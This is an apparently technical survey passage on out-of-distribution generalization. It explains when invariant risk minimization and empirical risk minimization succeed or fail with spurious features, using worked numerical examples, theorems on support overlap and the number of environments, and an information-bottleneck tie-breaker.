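Support overlap is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-dimensional example, the value (5, 5) lies far outside the training data, yet every hyperplane that fits the training labels gives it label 1, because (5, 5) is a sum of positive multiples of (2, 1) and (1, 2), which both have label 1. A new value is a problem only if the remaining candidates give it different labels.

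In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng and Jia (2022) use this observation to form a weaker assumption. They assume that every linear classifier that is optimal for the invariant features in training is also optimal in the unseen environments. An environment containing only (5, 5) and (−5, −5) satisfies this condition, but one containing (1, −1) does not. Their method uses this assumption and relies on counterfactual labels.

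Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming linear classifiers. Given any three two-class labeling rules on a countably infinite set of inputs, at least two agree on infinitely many inputs. A training set drawn only from those inputs can't distinguish between the two rules, however large it is. Infinitely many possible training inputs may therefore not be enough, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the training support needs to include the distinctions that the evaluation will test.

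When the invariant features are known, a learner can check whether the training data determine the label of a new input. Horowitz and Lee do this for a closely related model by computing the lowest and highest scores the input could get from weights consistent with the data. They fix the first weight at 1 and set limits on the others. If the second weight in the example must lie between −2 and 2, the score of (5, 5) is between 2.5 and 15, so its label is certain. The score of (1, −1) is between −1 and 1.5, which leaves its label uncertain. When a label is uncertain, their method either gives no label or picks one at random. Applying the method to photographs would first require extracting the invariant features.

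Other guarantees rely on additional structure or data. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several, including one for new combinations of familiar factors when each factor contributes separately and additively to the input. But recovering the factors would not alone determine the label of (1, −1), since the hyperplanes in the example give it different labels even when both features are known. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, give conditions under which a single sample from outside the training support is enough to identify the underlying variables, though the standard OOD setting does not provide a sample from the new environment.

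## Why invariance fails when the features are fully informative

The limit in the previous section does not apply when unseen environments contain no new values of the invariant features. Even then, IRM can fail if these features are fully informative, because its constraint does not rule out any predictor that ERM might choose.

### The whole input is invariant

The invariant features are a function of the input, so anyone who knows the whole input also knows them. In the fully informative case, the rest of the input then adds nothing:

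$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e] = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e, \Phi^*(X^e)] = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)].$$

By definition, the last expression is the same function of the invariant features in every environment. The expected label given the whole input is therefore also the same function in every environment, so a representation that keeps the whole input, including the background, counts as invariant. For labels 0 and 1, the expected label is the probability of label 1, so the argument covers classification as well as regression.

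The proportion of cows among photographs with grass changes between environments, but the proportion among photographs that show a cow's shape on grass stays the same. Adding the background to the shape therefore doesn't violate the invariance constraint.

It follows that ERM and IRM have the same solutions, provided the model can represent the function $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. This function achieves the lowest possible risk in every training environment. Any predictor with the lowest average risk therefore also has the lowest risk in each environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. Conversely, any IRM solution has the lowest average risk, so it is also an ERM solution.

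Ahuja and colleagues described this agreement in 2020 for covariate shift. They also calculated how many training examples are enough for each method. Their bound for IRM is slightly higher than ERM's and can be much higher if the constraint has to hold very precisely.

Because $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ depends only on the invariant features, a learner that found it would be right everywhere. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this point about tasks in which a stable feature determines the label, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. But training data determine the function only on inputs that occur in training. Other predictors can match it on those inputs and differ elsewhere, and comparing the training environments gives no reason to prefer one predictor over another.

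### An example with two bits

In their 2021 paper, Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with two binary features, adapting an example from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). The invariant feature $x_{inv}$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is equal to it. The spurious feature $x_{spu}$ agrees with $x_{inv}$ with probability $p^e$, which is above one half in every training environment but differs between them. A linear classifier predicts label 1 if

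$$w_{inv}\,x_{inv} + w_{spu}\,x_{spu} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{inv} + w_{spu}).$$

Moving all terms to the left gives the score $w_{inv}(x_{inv} - \tfrac12) + w_{spu}(x_{spu} - \tfrac12)$. In training, each bracket is either $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, so the invariant feature determines the sign whenever $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$. Every classifier that meets this condition has zero training error.

Each of these classifiers also satisfies the IRM constraint, because nothing can improve on zero error in any environment. Adding more environments with other values of $p^e$, even infinitely many, does not help, since they contain the same four points.

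The next table shows the predictions of a classifier with weights 1 and 0.5, which has a threshold of 0.75.

| $x_{inv}$ | $x_{spu}$ | Occurs in training | Weighted sum | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | No | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

When $x_{inv}$ is 0, the classifier is wrong for any $x_{spu}$ of 1.5 or more. A smaller spurious weight only moves this threshold further out. With a weight of 0.01, the errors begin at $x_{spu} = 50.5$. Only a classifier with $w_{spu} = 0$ is right for every possible value of the spurious feature.

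### New values and reversed correlations

In this example, a classifier with zero training error does no worse when the spurious correlation reverses in the test environment, which is the shift that accounts of spurious features often describe. The table compares three classifiers. The last one copies $x_{spu}$ when it is 0 or 1 and predicts 1 when it is 3.

| Environment | Error using $x_{inv}$ only | Error with weights 1 and 0.5 | Error using $x_{spu}$ only |
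|---|---|---|---|
| Training, features agree 90% of the time | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Features agree 10% of the time | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| $x_{spu}$ is always 3, labels equally common | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| $x_{spu}$ is always 3, label is always 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The reversal hurts only the classifier that uses $x_{spu}$ alone, which is not a solution of ERM or IRM because it makes mistakes in training. A classifier with no training errors already handles the exceptions, such as cows on sand, and still does if they become the majority. It can fail when the spurious feature takes a new value.

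This holds only if training includes some exceptions. If the features always agree in training, copying $x_{spu}$ gives zero error in every training environment and satisfies the constraint. The classifier then gets a cow on sand wrong, since this is a new combination of familiar values. Deng and Jia treat spurious features that can separate the training labels by themselves as a distinct failure of the invariance constraint.

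It also holds only for exact solutions. Gradient descent approaches the right classifier slowly even in the two-bit example, and a model that has not finished training may still make mistakes when the correlation reverses.

### The general theorem

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for their fully informative model of classification, in which the lowest possible error is the flip probability $q$. They keep the margin and the bounded invariant features of the impossibility theorem, and add support overlap for the invariant features and a bound on the spurious features in training. The theorem has two parts:

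- If support overlap holds for the invariant and spurious features jointly, ERM and IRM both achieve OOD generalization. Some of their solutions give weight to the spurious features and still have an error of $q$ in every environment.
- If the spurious features do not satisfy support overlap, ERM and IRM both fail. No classifier that gives weight to the spurious features then has an error of $q$ in every environment.

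The proof begins by constructing a classifier that uses the spurious features without making any additional mistakes in training. It takes the true weights on the invariant features and adds a small weight vector on the spurious ones. As with the tilted hyperplanes in the previous section, a short enough vector changes no training score by more than half the margin, so no prediction changes. The new classifier has error $q$ in each training environment. Since no classifier can do better, it solves both ERM and IRM.

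Suppose joint support overlap holds. Any solution must have an error of $q$ in every training environment, and its error would be more than $q$ in any environment where it disagreed with the true rule with positive probability. It therefore agrees with the true rule on all combinations of feature values that occur in training (apart from a set of probability zero if the features are continuous). Joint overlap means that unseen environments contain no other combinations, so the solution agrees with the true rule in those environments too.

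Without overlap for the spurious features, any classifier that gives them weight has error $1-q$ in some environment. When the invariant features are fixed, moving the spurious features far enough in one direction changes the classifier's prediction but not the label given by the true rule. An environment that contains only the resulting point produces this error.

ERM and IRM fail here in the sense that their solutions include classifiers that fail. The true rule is also a solution, and a training algorithm may find it. Because the theorem covers only what the two objectives guarantee, it can't be used to predict which solution a particular algorithm will reach.

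The proof also requires more than a lack of overlap, because it relies on the spurious features taking arbitrary values. In the two-bit example, although $x_{spu} = 0.5$ does not appear in training, every classifier with zero training error is still right there because the spurious term in the score is zero. But any value above 1 or below 0 makes some of these classifiers fail.

The theorem does not cover the case where the invariant and spurious features each satisfy support overlap but the pair does not. The example in which $x_{spu}$ always agrees with $x_{inv}$ in training shows that both methods can fail in this case too.

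For photographs, overlap is probably even harder to achieve for the spurious features than for the invariant ones. A coyote at a new camera-trap location may look much like the coyotes in training, but the background there does not appear in the training data.

### Why linear regression is spared

In the fully informative case, both ERM and IRM succeed at linear regression without any support overlap. The best weights $w$ for squared loss satisfy

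$$\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The matrix on the left contains the average products of all pairs of input features. If it has full rank, the equation has only one solution. In the fully informative linear model, the true weights on the invariant features, with zero weight on the spurious ones, satisfy the equation. With enough data, ERM and IRM must therefore both find these weights. The resulting predictor ignores the spurious features, so it remains correct when they take new values.

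To compare this with the two-bit example, write the two values of each feature as −1 and 1, and let the label be the number $x_{inv}$. If the features agree with probability $p$ in the pooled training data, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2p-1 \\ 2p-1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant $4p(1-p)$, so it has full rank unless the features always agree or always disagree. When it has full rank, only the weights 1 and 0 give zero squared error. With weights 1 and 0.5, the prediction is off by 0.5 at each of the four points, so the squared error is 0.25. A classifier with the same weights makes no mistakes, so reducing the spurious weight would not lower the number of mistakes.

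As in the previous section, the guarantee requires a linear predictor. The function $x_{inv} + x_{spu}^2 - 1$ also fits the training data perfectly, because $x_{spu}^2$ is always 1 there, but it is off by 8 when $x_{spu} = 3$.

### Whether another loss would help

The theorem uses the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes regardless of how far a score is from the threshold. This loss also weakens the IRM constraint. In the two-bit example, the best way to predict the label from $x_{spu}$ alone is to copy it in every training environment. The spurious feature on its own therefore satisfies the constraint, even though its accuracy varies between environments. A loss that evaluates probabilities would detect this variation.

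However, such a loss does not solve the problem of choosing between classifiers that use both features. When the labels contain no noise, the logarithmic loss approaches zero as the weights grow, for any classifier with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$. For example, multiplying the weights 1 and 0.5 and the threshold 0.75 by 40 brings the loss below 0.0001 at each of the four points. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is then also close to zero, so the penalty does almost nothing to discourage use of the spurious feature.

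Label noise can make the logarithmic loss more useful. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random and all four combinations of features occur. Very large weights would incur a high loss on the flipped labels. Logistic regression has a single best solution, which gives 90% probability to the label that matches $x_{inv}$ and puts no weight on $x_{spu}$. As in linear regression, this works because the model can represent the correct probabilities in only one way.

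Ahuja and colleagues show that the same problem occurs with a different model. Their classifier outputs a probability of $1-q$ for label 1 if the weighted sum reaches the threshold, and $q$ otherwise. Whenever $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$, these probabilities are correct at all four points. All such classifiers therefore have the same logarithmic loss, whether or not they use the spurious feature.

### Whether a larger margin would help

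If several classifiers fit the training data equally well, one could choose the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, ordinary training by gradient descent on the logarithmic loss already tends toward the max-margin classifier.

In the two-bit example, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point is

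$$\frac{w_{inv} - |w_{spu}|}{2\sqrt{w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2}}.$$

The margin is 0.5 with weights 1 and 0, and 0.22 with weights 1 and 0.5. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* also notes. But Ahuja and colleagues point out that this is peculiar to the example, and say there is no such guarantee in their general model, where the labels can be noisy and the input mixes the features.

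Mixing alone can change the answer. Suppose the feature values are again written as −1 and 1, and the learner receives the inputs $x_1 = x_{inv}$ and $x_2 = 2x_{inv} + x_{spu}$. The training points with label 1 are then (1, 3) and (1, 1), and those with label 0 are (−1, −1) and (−1, −3). The max-margin boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, at a distance of 1.41 from the nearest points. Using $x_1$ alone would give a distance of only 1. In terms of the original features, the max-margin score is $3x_{inv} + x_{spu}$, which gives the wrong label when $x_{inv} = 1$ and $x_{spu} = -4$. A pure rotation would not have this effect because it preserves distances.

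Unequal group sizes can also move the boundary. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes data in which the examples that follow the spurious correlation lie closer to the boundary than the exceptions. Suppose the invariant feature can take several values, and the label is its sign. Among the examples with label 1, those with $x_{spu} = 1$ have invariant values as low as 0.5, while the exceptions, with $x_{spu} = -1$, have values of at least 1. The other class is the mirror image. The max-margin classifier then gives the invariant feature four times the weight of the spurious one, and its margin is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that uses only the invariant feature.

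Puli and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input is an exact copy of the label. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, and they multiply it by 10 to make it easier to learn. The other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logarithmic loss gets every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

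The classifier fails this test even though the shortcut has no new values. This is consistent with the earlier claim that a reversed correlation is harmless, because that claim assumes unlimited data. With unlimited data, a linear classifier could have zero error only by ignoring the noise and relying more on the exact copy than on the shortcut, so it would still be correct after the reversal. With 1,000 examples, only about 100 are exceptions to the shortcut, and the classifier can memorize them using the noise.

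Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier will probably do this when the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's scale is large enough. A small weight on the shortcut then gives most examples a large margin. To correct the exceptions, the classifier sets its noise weights to the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The benefit to each exception grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the effect on other examples grows only with the square root of that number. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

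In models that fit noisy training labels almost perfectly, more label noise strengthens the preference for spurious features (*Understanding Domain Generalization*, 2024). Such models can use either the invariant or the spurious features and memorize the examples that don't fit. One likely reason for the shift is that noise narrows the gap in how many examples each choice leaves to memorize. If a spurious feature agrees with the clean label 90% of the time, it leaves 10% of the examples to memorize, compared with none for the invariant feature. When 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the figures are 30% for the spurious feature and 25% for the invariant one.

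Penalizing large weights does not restore the guarantee. According to Ahuja and colleagues, ERM and IRM still fail with the two usual penalties, one on the sum of the squared weights and the other on the sum of their absolute values. The second penalty favors classifiers that use few inputs, but such classifiers can still depend on many features when each input mixes several of them.

Puli and colleagues propose making the margins equal instead of making the smallest one as large as possible. In their simulation, if there are more examples than inputs, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must put all its weight on the exact copy of the label. Much as in linear regression, this is because the equations have only one solution. With labels −1 and 1, equal margins mean that every score is the same multiple of its label.

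This result depends on having an input that is an exact copy of the label. Suppose instead that the stable feature takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, the label is its sign, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. No linear classifier can then have equal margins on all examples. Least-squares regression on the labels comes as close as possible, measured by squared error, with a weight of 0.30 on the stable feature and 0.33 on the shortcut. It misclassifies 5% of the training examples, although the stable feature alone would classify them all correctly. A more flexible model could equalize the margins by first converting the stable feature into its sign, but it would have to learn this conversion from the same data.

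## How invariance works, and where it fails, when the features are partially informative

When the invariant features are fully informative, the IRM objective doesn't favor dropping the background. When they are only partially informative, the background adds information about the label. If that information changes between training environments, the best way to use it changes too, which IRM can detect. But a spurious feature can still satisfy the constraint if it adds no information of its own, or if there are too few environments.

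### What changes between environments

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the successful case with a regression example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using smaller numbers:

$$Y = X_{inv} + \epsilon, \qquad X_{spu} = Y + \zeta.$$

The variables $X_{inv}$, $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The variance of $\zeta$ is always 1, and the variance of both $X_{inv}$ and $\epsilon$ is $s$, which is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label, as in the first section's example, but here the copying works the same way in both environments. Only the variances of the label noise and $X_{inv}$ change. The table gives the best weights and the mean squared error for each environment.

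| Features used | Weights, first environment | Error | Weights, second environment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $X_{spu}$ only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $X_{inv}$ and $X_{spu}$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only the regression on $X_{inv}$ has the same weight in both environments. To see why the others change, note that anyone who knows $X_{inv}$ can subtract it from $X_{spu}$ to get $\epsilon + \zeta$, which is a noisy measurement of the label noise. The best estimate of $\epsilon$ is a fraction $s/(s+1)$ of this measurement, so the best prediction is

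$$X_{inv} + \frac{s}{s+1}\,(X_{spu} - X_{inv}).$$

The best fraction depends on the ratio of label noise to copying noise, which differs between environments. In the fully informative case, the best fraction is zero in every environment, so comparing environments reveals no difference.

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Its average training error is 0.60, compared with 1.5 for the invariant predictor. But it can do far worse than the invariant predictor in an unseen environment, as in the first section's example.

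Minimizing the worst training error instead of the average would not help. In this example, it gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which rely on the spurious feature even more than ERM's weights do. Arjovsky and colleagues prove in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors.

For linear predictors, they also show that the IRM constraint is equivalent to a simple test: rescaling the prediction must not lower the error in any training environment. For weights $a$ on $X_{inv}$ and $b$ on $X_{spu}$, this gives

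$$s\,\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2 - a - 2b\big] + b^2 = 0.$$

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse, so infinitely many predictors satisfy the equation. With two, the equation must hold for both values of $s$, which requires the bracket and $b$ to be zero. This leaves $a^2 = a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. Setting $a = 0$ predicts zero every time, with an average error of 3, so IRM selects $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

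The variance of the label given $X_{inv}$ changes from 1 to 2, so a method that requires the whole distribution of prediction errors to stay the same would reject the invariant feature too. IRM accepts it because the expected label is still the same function of $X_{inv}$.

As the label noise increases, the best weight on the spurious feature approaches 1, so ERM relies on it increasingly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports a similar pattern in text classification. When the share of wrong labels increased and the shortcut stayed the same, ERM relied more on the shortcut and did very badly on test data with the correlation reversed. Label noise had little effect on IRM.

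### The guarantee for linear regression

Ahuja and colleagues restate the main theorem of *Invariant Risk Minimization* for the linear regression model of the first section. If there are $d$ inputs and more than $2d$ training environments in linear general position, every IRM solution with a nonzero representation achieves OOD generalization. The theorem covers both the fully and partially informative cases.

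Linear general position is a requirement that the environments differ enough. Let $v^*$ be the true weights on the inputs, $v$ some other weights that a learner might choose, and $x = v - v^*$ the difference between them. Half the gradient of the squared error at $v$ in environment $e$ is

$$g^e(x) = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e].$$

This vector describes how the error in that environment responds to a small change in each weight. A linear representation of rank $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. The constraint requires that no change in the weights on these combinations lower the error in any environment. The gradients from all environments must therefore lie in the $d-r$ dimensions that the representation discards.

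Training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if their gradients span more than $d-r$ dimensions for every nonzero $x$. The gradients then can't all lie in the discarded dimensions, so only $v^*$ satisfies the constraint.

The definition also requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments. With ten inputs, that is more than 19 environments for a representation of rank 1 and more than 7 for one of rank 5. This bound is largest at rank 1, where it equals $2d-1$, so more than $2d$ environments are enough for any rank.

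Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the collections of environments that violate the span condition have measure zero, which means that environments with randomly chosen averages would almost never violate it. Real environments may still violate it, for example if they are random halves of a single dataset. The number of environments in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. In the regression example, $d$ is 2 and the theorem requires at least five environments, but two were enough.

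The condition involves only averages of products, so it does not require support overlap. Replacing each Gaussian variable in the regression example with a uniform one of the same variance would leave the weights unchanged. $X_{inv}$ would then never exceed 2.45 in training, but the predictor would still be correct on average at $X_{inv} = 100$.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and an exact constraint, so environments that differ only slightly can satisfy the theorem's conditions in principle but still cause problems in practice. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that if the training environments are very similar and spurious features give a low training error, a representation based on those features can satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the IRMv1 constraint.

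In the regression example with variances of 1 and 2, the ERM predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant one unless the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 16. With variances of 1 and 1.1, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 860. The ERM predictor's advantage in training error is still large, but its penalty is about 90 times smaller than with variances of 1 and 2. In a finite sample, random variation could easily hide a difference this small.

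### A spurious feature that adds no information

In classification, a single problem can contain one spurious feature that invariance removes and another that it does not. Ahuja and colleagues construct an example with three binary features. One could think of them as the animal in a photograph, the ground, and a watermark that the labeling software adds:

$$Y^e = X_{inv}^e \oplus N^e, \qquad X_{ground}^e = X_{inv}^e \oplus V^e, \qquad X_{mark}^e = Y^e \oplus W^e.$$

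The ground depends on the animal, and the watermark depends on the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. Suppose the two animals are equally common, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the ground differs from the animal in 10% of the pictures. The watermark differs from the label in 5% of the pictures in the first training environment and 15% in the second. The invariant feature is only partially informative because the watermark helps predict which labels are wrong.

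If training uses the logarithmic loss and the predictor can give any probability to each combination of features, then, as *Against All Likelihood* notes, the IRM constraint reduces to a conditional independence: once the representation is known, the environment must give no further information about the label. The table shows whether several representations meet this condition.

| Features kept | Example | Probability of label 1, first environment | Second environment | Satisfies the constraint |
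|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal 0 | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Animal and ground | Animal 0, ground 1 | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Ground | Ground 1 | 74% | 74% | Yes |
| Animal and watermark | Animal 0, watermark 1 | 83% | 59% | No |
| Watermark | Watermark 1 | 95% | 85% | No |

IRM excludes the watermark, whether alone or combined with the animal. Among the remaining representations, it selects one with the lowest loss. The ground alone leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the label, while the animal leaves 0.72 bits, with or without the ground. IRM can therefore select either the animal alone or the animal and the ground together.

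As in the two-bit example in the previous section, a solution may therefore give weight to the ground and fail when the ground takes a new value, however many training environments there are. Among solutions that do equally well in training, an information bottleneck constraint would select one that uses only the animal.

ERM would also use the watermark. Predicting the label from the watermark gives a training error of 10%, compared with 20% from the animal, so IRM gives up some accuracy in environments where the watermark is reliable.

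As in the previous section, a loss that only counted mistakes would make the constraint too weak to reject the watermark. IRMv1 can also miss a change of this kind, because it only tests whether rescaling the prediction helps. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a two-bit problem in which IRMv1 generalizes worse than ERM, even with infinitely many training environments.

Ahuja and colleagues extend the example to any number of invariant features and copies, with representations that either keep or drop each feature. Two environments are enough to reject every representation that contains a copy of the label, provided the copies' error rates differ between the environments. Copies of the invariant features can remain, and IRM fails for the same reason as before.

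A partially informative problem can thus contain spurious features that behave exactly as in the fully informative case. Each spurious feature's behavior depends on whether it adds information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. The watermark adds 0.49 bits in the first environment and 0.26 in the second, while the ground adds none in either. Some features also need to be considered together. If one feature is a random bit and another is the XOR ($\oplus$) of that bit and the label noise, neither alone gives any information about the noise, but together they determine it.

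### Too few environments

Even spurious features that do add information can satisfy the constraint if there are too few environments to expose them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, determine how many environments IRM needs in a model of two-class classification. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the features are Gaussian:

$$Z_{inv} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{inv},\ \sigma_{inv}^2 I), \qquad Z_{spu}^e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu^e,\ (\sigma^e)^2 I).$$

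The invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features depend on the environment. All the features are Gaussian and can take any value, so support overlap holds for all of them. The failures here are therefore not caused by values outside the training support.

Let $n$ be the number of training environments and $d_{spu}$ the number of spurious features. Suppose that the input is a linear function of the features and that the learner has unlimited data. The theorem has two parts:

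- If $n > d_{spu}$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. That classifier is then the best one for its representation in every possible environment.
- If $n \le d_{spu}$ and the vectors $\mu^e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training risk than the best predictor based on the invariant features alone, whether the risk is the logistic loss or the error rate.

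The best invariant predictor is therefore the solution of IRM if and only if $n > d_{spu}$. With $n \le d_{spu}$ environments, IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features over the best invariant predictor, whereas in the ground example the two kinds of predictor tied.

The proof combines several spurious features into one whose relation to the label looks stable. The best weight on a Gaussian feature in this model is twice its mean for label 1, divided by its variance. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for label 1 are 1.5 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. The best weights are then 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, so a representation that keeps both features separately violates the constraint. Their sum has mean 2 for label 1 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 2 in both,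 and a representation that keeps only the sum satisfies the constraint.

The next table adds one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and assumes that the classes are equally common.

| Environment | Means of the spurious features | Error using the invariant feature | Error using the sum | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 1.5 and 0.5 | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Second training | 0.5 and 1.5 | 16% | 8% | 4% |
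| Unseen | −1.5 and −0.5 | 16% | 92% | 72% |

IRM chooses the invariant feature together with the sum, which has the lowest training error of the three. The resulting classifier does worse than chance in the unseen environment.

A third training environment with means 1 and 0.5 would rule out the sum, because the best weight on it there is 1.5. No other combination of the two features would pass either. If all variances are equal, a combination passes only when the vectors of means lie on a common line that does not contain the origin. With more features, they must lie on a hyperplane that does not contain the origin. Any two points in the plane lie on a line, but three usually do not. If the variances differ, the same argument applies after dividing each vector by its environment's variance.

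Each environment after the first removes one dimension of the spurious information that a representation can keep while satisfying the constraint. With 100 spurious features, it can keep 91 dimensions at ten environments, one at 100, and none at 101. The watermark example needed only two environments because its representations could not mix features, so they could not combine copies into something that looked stable.

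A representation can even satisfy the constraint without using any invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when $n \le d_{spu}$, some predictor based only on spurious features satisfies the constraint and has lower error than the best invariant predictor in every environment where its combined feature separates the classes well enough. The sum in the table is an example, with training errors of 8% and 16%. In small numerical examples, they found that such predictors often existed until the number of environments approached the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

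They also criticize the number of environments required in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which grows with the dimension of the input. That dimension can be far larger than the number of underlying features. Suppose 10 invariant and 100 spurious features determine an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each. For a representation of rank 110, the original theorem would require about 152,000 environments, whereas the new one requires 101. Even when the input has no extra dimensions, the original condition is slightly stricter. The original theorem also does not connect the rank of the representation to the objective that IRM minimizes, or cover what happens with fewer environments.

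Having more environments than spurious features still seems unrealistic for photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves say it may be unlikely. They also extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, such as penalizing differences in risk between environments.

Data with more classes can reduce the number of environments needed, at least for a different method. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) looks for the spurious directions by comparing class averages across environments. In its model, the class averages of the invariant features are the same in every environment, so any difference must come from the spurious features. With $k$ classes, each additional environment provides $k$ such differences, and $\lceil d_{spu}/k \rceil + 1$ environments suffice. For 100 spurious features and ten classes, the method needs 11 environments instead of 101. This reduction depends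 on the classes providing different information. In the two-class model above, the averages for one label are the negative of those for the other, so the second class adds no information.

### Nonlinear representations

Counting environments works because each one removes a dimension from the possible linear solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues considered a similar argument for nonlinear representations but could not formulate a suitable condition and prove that it usually holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in their model, the idea fails for the penalized form of IRM.

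One can construct a predictor that uses different features in different regions. For each combination of training environment and label, a ball surrounds the average of the spurious features and is large enough to contain nearly all the examples. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, as ERM would. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, balls with a radius of about 14 leave out fewer than four training examples in a million. The invariance penalty is therefore extremely small, and an ordinary dataset would probably contain no example that distinguishes this predictor from the best invariant one.

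If an unseen environment's averages are far enough from all the training averages, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor acts as ERM would. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error can exceed 97%. Support overlap formally holds because Gaussian features can take any value, but values that occur a few times in a million have almost no influence on training.

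Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM succeeds here only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should do about as well. But the theorem shows only that a bad predictor can score nearly as well as a good one, or better. To become such a predictor, a neural network would have to learn an unusual rule, switching features at the edge of the training data, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent would find this rule.

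## Adding an information bottleneck constraint

In both the two-bit example and the ground and watermark example, some IRM solutions use a spurious feature and others do not, but all do equally well in training. Ahuja and colleagues break such ties with an information bottleneck constraint, which selects the solution whose representation or output has the least entropy.

### The original method

The idea comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 2000), which deals with summarizing a signal $X$ when only some of its content matters. The summary $T$ should keep a fixed amount of information about another variable $Y$ while keeping as few bits of $X$ as possible. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) writes this as

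$$\min \; I(X;T) \quad \text{such that} \quad I(Y;T) \ge \alpha,$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\alpha$ is the number of bits to keep. The summary can't contain more information about $Y$ than $X$ does, so $\alpha$ can be at most $I(X;Y)$.

Another form combines the two goals in one objective, $I(X;T) - \beta\, I(Y;T)$. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains that only compression matters when $\beta$ is close to zero, and that prediction becomes more important as $\beta$ grows.

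In general, $T$ may depend on $X$ in a random way. If it is a deterministic function of $X$, anyone who knows $X$ also knows $T$, and so

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X) = H(T).$$

The entropy of the representation then directly measures how much of the input the representation keeps. The method uses only one joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, so on its own it does not compare environments.

### Choosing between equally accurate representations

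In the two-bit example, the label equals the invariant feature, and the spurious feature usually agrees with it. The table compares four representations when the features agree 90% of the time.

| Features kept | Entropy of the representation | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 10% |
| Invariant only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0% |

Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has one bit of entropy. Given the invariant feature, the spurious feature adds 0.47 bits, for a total of 1.47 bits. Ahuja and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 nats for either feature alone and 1.02 nats for both together.

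Minimizing entropy alone would favor a representation that keeps no features. Requiring zero training error rules out that representation and the one with only the spurious feature. Of the two that remain, the one with only the invariant feature has lower entropy. The combined objective also selects it for any $\beta$ above 1, but favors keeping no features for any $\beta$ below 1.

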